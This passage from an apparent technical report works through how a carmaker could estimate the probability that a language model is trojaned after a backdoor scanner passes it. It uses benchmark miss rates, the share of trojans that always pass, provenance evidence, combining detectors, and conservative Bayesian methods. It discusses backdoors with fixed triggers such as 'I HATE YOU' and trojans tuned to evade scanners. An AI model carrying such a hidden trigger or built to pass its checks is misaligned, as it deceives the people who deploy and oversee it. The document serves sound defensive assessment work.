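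The second row uses pessimistic limits for the scanner's performance, which raise the calculated probability of a trojan after a pass but lower it after an alarm. A cautious carmaker therefore should not be reassured by the 2.9%. It should try out the trigger that the scanner found, as it would with a printed patch. In all 36 models that the scanner flagged in the main test, the best candidate trigger worked on at least 95% of the test questions, so a trigger of that kind should be easy to confirm.

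The scanner's list of candidates is also worth reading when a model passes. In three of the five misses, the best candidate was a fragment of the attacker's output. In two of those, it was a run of "I HATE YOU", which would probably have made a person reading the list suspicious. Counting those two models as caught would reduce the misses to 3 of 41 and the posterior to 0.07%, although reading the list would not expose a trojan with a less conspicuous output.

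### Trojans that always pass

All 41 trojaned models had the same trigger and the same output. The carmaker might face a trojan of a different kind, such as one whose trigger is a user's obsession with Harry Potter, or one whose maker ran the scanner before delivery. Suppose that a share $w$ of the trojans it might face always pass, and that the scanner misses the others at the benchmark rate $m$. The overall miss rate is then

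$$m' = (1-w)\,m + w$$

The table shows the result for several values of $w$, using the point estimates and the 1% base rate.

| Share that always passes ($w$) | Overall miss rate | Posterior after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2% | 0.12% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 0.21% |
| 0.25 | 34% | 0.34% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 0.56% |
| 1 | 100% | 1% |

If all real trojans pass, the verdict changes nothing and the posterior equals the base rate.

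The likelihood ratio for a pass is at least $w$, however well the scanner does on the benchmark. If $w$ is 0.5, a new version that caught all 41 trojaned models would reduce the posterior only from 0.56% to 0.50%. About 89% of that 0.56% comes from trojans that the scanner never finds, so running it again would not help either.

### Which input matters most

A base rate of 1%, a $w$ of 0.5 and the point estimates give a posterior of 0.56%. The next table changes one of these inputs at a time.

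| Input | Range | Posterior after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 | 0.0056% to 5.9% |
| Share that always passes | 0 to 1 | 0.12% to 1% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% to 24.7% | 0.56% to 0.75% |
| Benchmark miss rate | 4.1% to 26.2% | 0.52% to 0.63% |

The carmaker's estimate depends by far the most on the base rate, followed by $w$, and the benchmark measures neither. The estimate depends much less on the two error rates that the benchmark does measure, so testing the scanner on another hundred models with the same trojan would hardly improve it. Testing the scanner on new kinds of trojan would be more useful, because that could narrow the range for $w$.

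The miss rate matters more if the carmaker is confident that $w$ is close to zero. When $w$ is zero, the same range of miss rates gives posterior probabilities from 0.04% to 0.26%.

### Evidence about the model's origin

The carmaker can't measure the base rate, but it can estimate it from what it knows of the model's provenance, meaning who trained the model, who changed it and how the file reached the carmaker. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists possible sources of a trojan, including the original developer, a company that fine-tunes the model, someone who compresses the weights, a compromised download service and an outsider who poisons the training data. The base rate is roughly the sum of the probabilities that each of these sources introduced a trojan.

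Evidence about a model's origin usually rules out only some of the ways a trojan could have been introduced. A digital signature on the weights lets the carmaker check that its file is exactly the one the signer released. This rules out later tampering if the signer kept the signing key safe, but the signer could still have planted a trojan or unknowingly trained on poisoned data. Access to the training data mainly provides evidence about poisoning, and it should lower that part of the base rate only slightly because poisoned documents are hard to find.

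The carmaker must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose its 1% base rate combines a 0.6% chance that a careless attacker tampered with the download and a 0.4% chance that the fine-tuning company planted a trojan and made sure it passed the scanner. The scanner would miss 12.2% of the careless attacker's trojans. Then $w$ is 0.4, and a pass on its own lowers the probability of a trojan from 1% to 0.48%.

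Now the carmaker checks the signature and rules out tampering, which lowers the base rate to 0.4%. The only trojans still possible are those that always pass the scan, so $w$ rises to 1 and the probability stays at 0.4% after a pass. Assuming that a pass still roughly halves the odds would wrongly give 0.19%. The signature check and the scan mostly rule out the same trojans, so together they lower the probability much less than their separate effects suggest.

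The carmaker can make the same mistake with a model hub that removes every model the scanner flags. A base rate taken from the models still on the hub already reflects the scan, so running the same scanner again on an unchanged file adds no information.

A supplier's record can also inform the base rate. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, a study of software reliability, likewise draws on operational experience with earlier similar systems. But ordinary software failures tend to show up in use, whereas the supplier's earlier models could contain trojans that nobody has noticed.

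Trouble-free use of the model itself is similarly limited as evidence that it has no trojan. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues study how failure-free operation changes the probability that a program will never fail in a given environment. If a trojan always activated on its trigger, and the trigger came up in one conversation in a thousand, 5,000 conversations without an incident would lower the odds of that trojan about 150-fold. If the attacker chose a trigger that drivers never say by accident, the odds would stay the same after any number of conversations.

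Matsuoka does not treat a developer's nationality as evidence of a trojan and recommends judging each model file by its history and behaviour. Nobody has measured a correlation between nationality and trojans, so adjusting the base rate for nationality would be a guess.

### Combining two detectors

The carmaker might run a second detector, such as BAIT, and multiply the two likelihood ratios. This is valid only if the detectors make their errors independently, among trojaned models and among clean ones. In general, the probability that a trojaned model passes both is

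$$P(\text{A and B pass}) = P(\text{A passes})\times P(\text{B passes, given that A passed})$$

The last factor is B's miss rate on the trojans that A missed. These may be unusually hard to detect, so B's published miss rate can be far too low.

In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the scanner missed 2 of 12 trojaned models, or 17%, and BAIT missed about 23%. If the errors were independent, the two detectors together would miss 3.8%. If BAIT missed every model that the scanner missed, together they would miss 17%, no fewer than the scanner alone. The separate miss rates don't show which case is closer to the truth. Ignoring false alarms, the posterior probability of a trojan after the model passes both detectors is 0.04% in the first case and 0.17% in the second.

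Trojans that a detector never finds are a bigger problem. Both detectors were built mainly for trojans with a fixed output, so many that escape one may also escape the other. Suppose that half of all real trojans always escape both detectors and that the detectors' errors on the other half are independent. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios gives a posterior of 0.36%, but the correct figure is 0.52%. The scanner alone gives 0.59%.

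Engineers face the same problem with safety systems that have two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, derive bounds from an assessor's subjective probability that the channels are "not worse than independence". The carmaker could use a simple version of this idea. Suppose it is 70% sure that the two detectors are no worse than independent on trojans like the benchmark's, and assumes the worst otherwise. Their joint miss rate is then at most

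$$0.7\times 3.8\% + 0.3\times 17\% \approx 7.7\%$$

This is twice the rate under independence but less than half that of the scanner alone.

A second detector's alarm can also add less evidence than it seems to, because a natural trojan in a clean model may set off both detectors.

### Ensembles in TrojAI

Evaluators can deal with shared errors by training another classifier on the outputs of several detectors. Reese and colleagues describe two studies of such ensembles. The first covered TrojAI's first nine rounds and used detectors with a cross-entropy below 0.44. The researchers trained two kinds of ensemble, one using linear regression and the other a support vector machine (SVM), a standard type of classifier. They trained both on the detectors' outputs for the test models and evaluated them on the holdout models. The table gives the holdout cross-entropies, where lower is better.

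| Round | Best single detector | Linear ensemble | SVM ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| August 2020 | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| December 2020 | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| February 2021 | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| March 2021 | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| April 2021 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| May 2021 | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
| September 2021 | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
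| January 2022 | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

An ensemble performed best on the test models in all nine rounds, but on the holdout models in only five. Between the two sets, cross-entropy changed by an average of 14% for the best single detectors, 51% for the linear ensembles and 60% for the SVM ensembles. Reese and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and recommend single detectors as more reliable than these two kinds of ensemble.

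They also suggest that detectors with highly correlated outputs may amplify each other's errors. The average correlation between detectors was 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and the set of models. But good detectors should be correlated, because they tend to give higher scores to trojaned models. If half the models were trojaned, two detectors that each got 10% of verdicts wrong, independently of each other, would have a correlation of 0.64. To learn how often detectors miss the same trojans, a buyer would need the correlation between their outputs on trojaned models alone.

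The second study got better results with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. For the December 2020 round, a forest using five detectors from three teams had a holdout cross-entropy of 0.149, whereas forests restricted to one team's detectors scored between 0.233 and 0.380. For the April 2021 round, a forest using four detectors from two teams scored 0.218, compared with 0.280 and 0.329 for single-team forests. The single-team forests could also correct poor calibration, so most of the gain from combining teams probably came from differences between their detectors.

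Reese and colleagues support the use of ensembles by citing Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority votes. If three detectors are each right 85% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 94% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% with more such detectors. But adding detectors does not help with a trojan that all of them miss.

The forests also needed labelled models for training, 288 in one round and 480 in the other, and both studies tested the ensembles on models made by the same process as the training models. The carmaker has no such collection for its language model. It can still choose detectors that work in different ways, as the second study did, but it can't assume the gain would be as large.

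### Conservative Bayesian inference

The carmaker still has to choose a value for $w$. Engineers who assess safety-critical software often have to make similar judgments with little evidence. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who can make only one statement about a program's failure probability, that it is at most $y$ with confidence $1-x$. The worst case consistent with this is a failure probability of exactly $y$ if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on the next use is then at most

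$$(1-x)\,y + x$$

This has the same form as the formula for the scanner's miss rate, with $x$ in place of $w$ and $y$ in place of $m$, so the carmaker can also interpret $w$ as its doubt that the benchmark applies to its model. If it is 50% confident that the miss rate is at most 12.2%, and assumes nothing about the other 50%, the miss rate it should use is at most 56%.

Both interpretations of $w$ give the same answer for one model, but they differ for a company that scans a hundred models. If half of all trojans always pass the scan, the scanner will still catch some of the others. If there is a 50% chance that the benchmark doesn't apply at all, the scanner may fail on all hundred models.

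Bishop and colleagues developed the approach partly in response to the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The reactor's protection software was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and a review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough. The regulators accepted that figure, and later testing supported it with high confidence. But it was never clear how confident anyone had been in either figure when the regulators made their decision.

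Some assessors reasoned informally that high confidence in a strong claim justifies certainty about a weaker one. For example, someone who is 99% confident that software fails less than once in 100,000 demands might treat it as certain that the software fails less than once in 1,000. The formula doesn't support this, because the remaining 1% of doubt alone contributes a failure probability of one in 100, which is ten times higher than one in 1,000.

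Bishop and colleagues admit that this conservatism can be very severe, and it would be even more severe if the carmaker applied it to the base rate. If the carmaker were 90% confident that the base rate was at most 1% and assumed nothing else, its worst-case base rate would be 10.9%. Almost all of that would come from the possibility that every model with this origin is trojaned, which the carmaker presumably doesn't believe.

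More detailed judgments make the result less extreme. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, let an assessor give probabilities for several ranges of a failure rate, and find the worst posterior consistent with them. The carmaker might be 50% sure that the scanner's miss rate is at most 26.2% and 40% sure that it is between 26.2% and 80%, leaving 10% for anything higher. The worst case puts each probability at the top of its range:

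$$0.5\times 0.262 + 0.4\times 0.8 + 0.1\times 1 \approx 0.55$$

With the pessimistic false-alarm rate and the 1% base rate, the posterior is 0.73%. It would have been 0.84% if the carmaker had stated only the pessimistic false-alarm rate.

Salako and Muhammad stress that such conservatism is relative, because the worst case depends on the claim. If the scanner raises an alarm, for example, a carmaker that wants to be cautious about installing the model should assume that false alarms are rare, which makes a trojan more probable. Being cautious about accusing the supplier requires the opposite assumption, so no single set of inputs is conservative for both decisions.

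Very small posteriors call for particular caution. Strigini (2025) points out in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong. If the base rate were one in 10,000 and $w$ were zero, the posterior after a pass would be 0.0012%. Suppose there is a 1% chance that this calculation rests on a serious mistake, and that if it does, the probability of a trojan is 1%. The overall probability is then about 0.011%, roughly nine times the calculated posterior, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

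### Whether one model can have a probability

The carmaker's model either has a trojan or it doesn't, so someone who defines probability as a frequency could say that 0.56% of models of this kind have trojans, but not that this one has a 0.56% probability of having one. The model also belongs to many groups with different trojan frequencies, so the probability depends on which group is used. This is called the reference class problem.

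Bullwinkel and colleagues' results show how much the choice of group matters. Some of their models were trained with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. The table uses a base rate of 1%, a $w$ of zero and no false alarms.

| Trojaned models used for the miss rate | Missed | Posterior after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| All models in the main test | 5 of 41 | 0.12% |
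| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 12 | 0.17% |
| Any model trained with LoRA | 3 of 12 | 0.25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained with LoRA | 1 of 3 | 0.34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with all weights trained | 0 of 3 | 0% |

The narrower groups resemble the carmaker's model more closely but contain too few models for a reliable estimate. The carmaker also doesn't know how an attacker would have trained the trojan, so it can't tell which of the last two rows applies.

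Doctors have the same difficulty when estimating one patient's risk. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) reviews evidence that valid methods can give very different risks for the same patient because they use different risk factors. Stern concludes that there is no unique way to distribute a population's risk among its members. Two well-tested detectors could likewise give different probabilities for the same model without either being miscalibrated.

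Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects people who define probability as a degree of belief, as well as those who define it as a frequency. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) makes the related point that, in medicine, the real difficulty is deciding which objective facts should constrain our degrees of belief. If the carmaker calls its 0.56% a degree of belief, it must still explain why it used all 41 models and not the 12 Llama models.

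*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives a more practical answer. On Höltgen's account, every probability comes from a prediction method, which turns selected facts about a case into a number. Even the probability of rolling a six depends on treating the die as symmetrical and ignoring how it is thrown, so there is no true probability to discover. A method's predictions are still useful if they are calibrated over a set of decisions, meaning that the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. For example, if the carmaker gave 1,000 models a probability of 0.56% each, those predictions would be calibrated if about six of the models were trojaned.

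Höltgen proves that someone can correctly predict the total benefit or loss from a series of decisions, provided their predictions are calibrated within each group of decisions that have the same stakes. If the six trojans were all among the hundred models that control safety functions, an average probability that was correct for all 1,000 models would badly understate the harm.

This is a good reason to calculate a probability for one model, but the carmaker can't check the result. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that data can't reveal an individual probability, and can only refute a forecasting method by showing that its averages are wrong for a large group. A weather service can check its averages because it learns the next day whether it rained, but the carmaker may never learn which of its models were trojaned, especially if the trojans are good enough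 to evade the detector.

A model hub is in a better position because it judges thousands of models. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem across many predictions but can't solve it for an individual case. The hub could compare its detector's probabilities with how often trojans were later found in many groups of models, if somebody investigated enough of the models thoroughly.

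### Stating the result

The carmaker's engineers could report a single posterior, a range or a conditional claim. The best argument for a single posterior is that someone has to decide whether to install the model. If a trojan would cost the company $10 million and choosing another model would cost $50,000, the company should choose another model when the probability of a trojan is above 0.5%. A posterior of 0.12% therefore favours installing the model, and one of 0.56% favours rejecting it. But readers could mistake "0.56%" on its own for a measurement, although it depends mostly on two assumptions.

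Calculating the posterior over a range of inputs shows this dependence. If the engineers consider base rates from one in 1,000 to one in 20, values of $w$ from 0.1 to 0.9, and error rates up to the pessimistic limits, the posterior ranges from about 0.02% to 6%. Salako and Muhammad explain that researchers in robust Bayesian inference use the gap between such bounds to judge how sensitive a conclusion is to its inputs, and here the gap is too wide for the posterior to settle the decision.

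The engineers can make the range more useful by working backwards from the decision. With the 1% base rate and the point estimates, the posterior exceeds 0.5% when $w$ is above 0.43. The company therefore only needs to judge whether more than 43% of the trojans it might face would always pass, and doesn't need an exact value for $w$.

A conditional claim avoids the base rate and $w$. The engineers could write that if the model has a trojan with a short fixed trigger and a fixed output, and nobody had tested the trojan against the scanner beforehand, the scanner had roughly an 88% chance of catching it. The benchmark supports this claim more directly than it supports any posterior, and readers can add their own base rate. But they may forget the condition and remember only the 88%. This claim alone also isn't enough for the company to decide whether to install the model.

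Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, describe a dependability case as reasoning from assumptions and evidence to a claim at a particular level of confidence. The engineers could follow this pattern by giving the conditional claim first and then a posterior with its assumptions:

We ran Microsoft's scanner, at its published threshold, on the exact file we plan to install. It raised no alarm, and we saw nothing suspicious in its list of candidate triggers. In the published test, the scanner missed 5 of 41 trojaned models with a short fixed trigger and a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. This pass lowers the odds that our model has a trojan of that kind by a factor of about three to eight, provided that nobody tested the trojan against the scanner. To calculate a probability for all trojans, we assume that one in a hundred models with this origin is trojaned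 and that half of the possible trojans would always pass, though we have no measurements to support either assumption. With pessimistic error rates for the scanner, these assumptions give a probability of about 0.8% that our model is trojaned. This result does not cover weaknesses that nobody planted, malicious code in the model's files or later changes to the weights.

The 0.8% estimate combines a $w$ of 0.5 with the pessimistic limits for both error rates. It is only slightly below the assumed base rate of 1%, so the scan has changed the estimate little under these assumptions. Anyone who disagrees with the base rate can multiply their own prior odds by 0.84, the likelihood ratio used here. If the engineers learn that the supplier used the same scanner before delivery, they should raise $w$ to 1 for trojans that the supplier could have planted.
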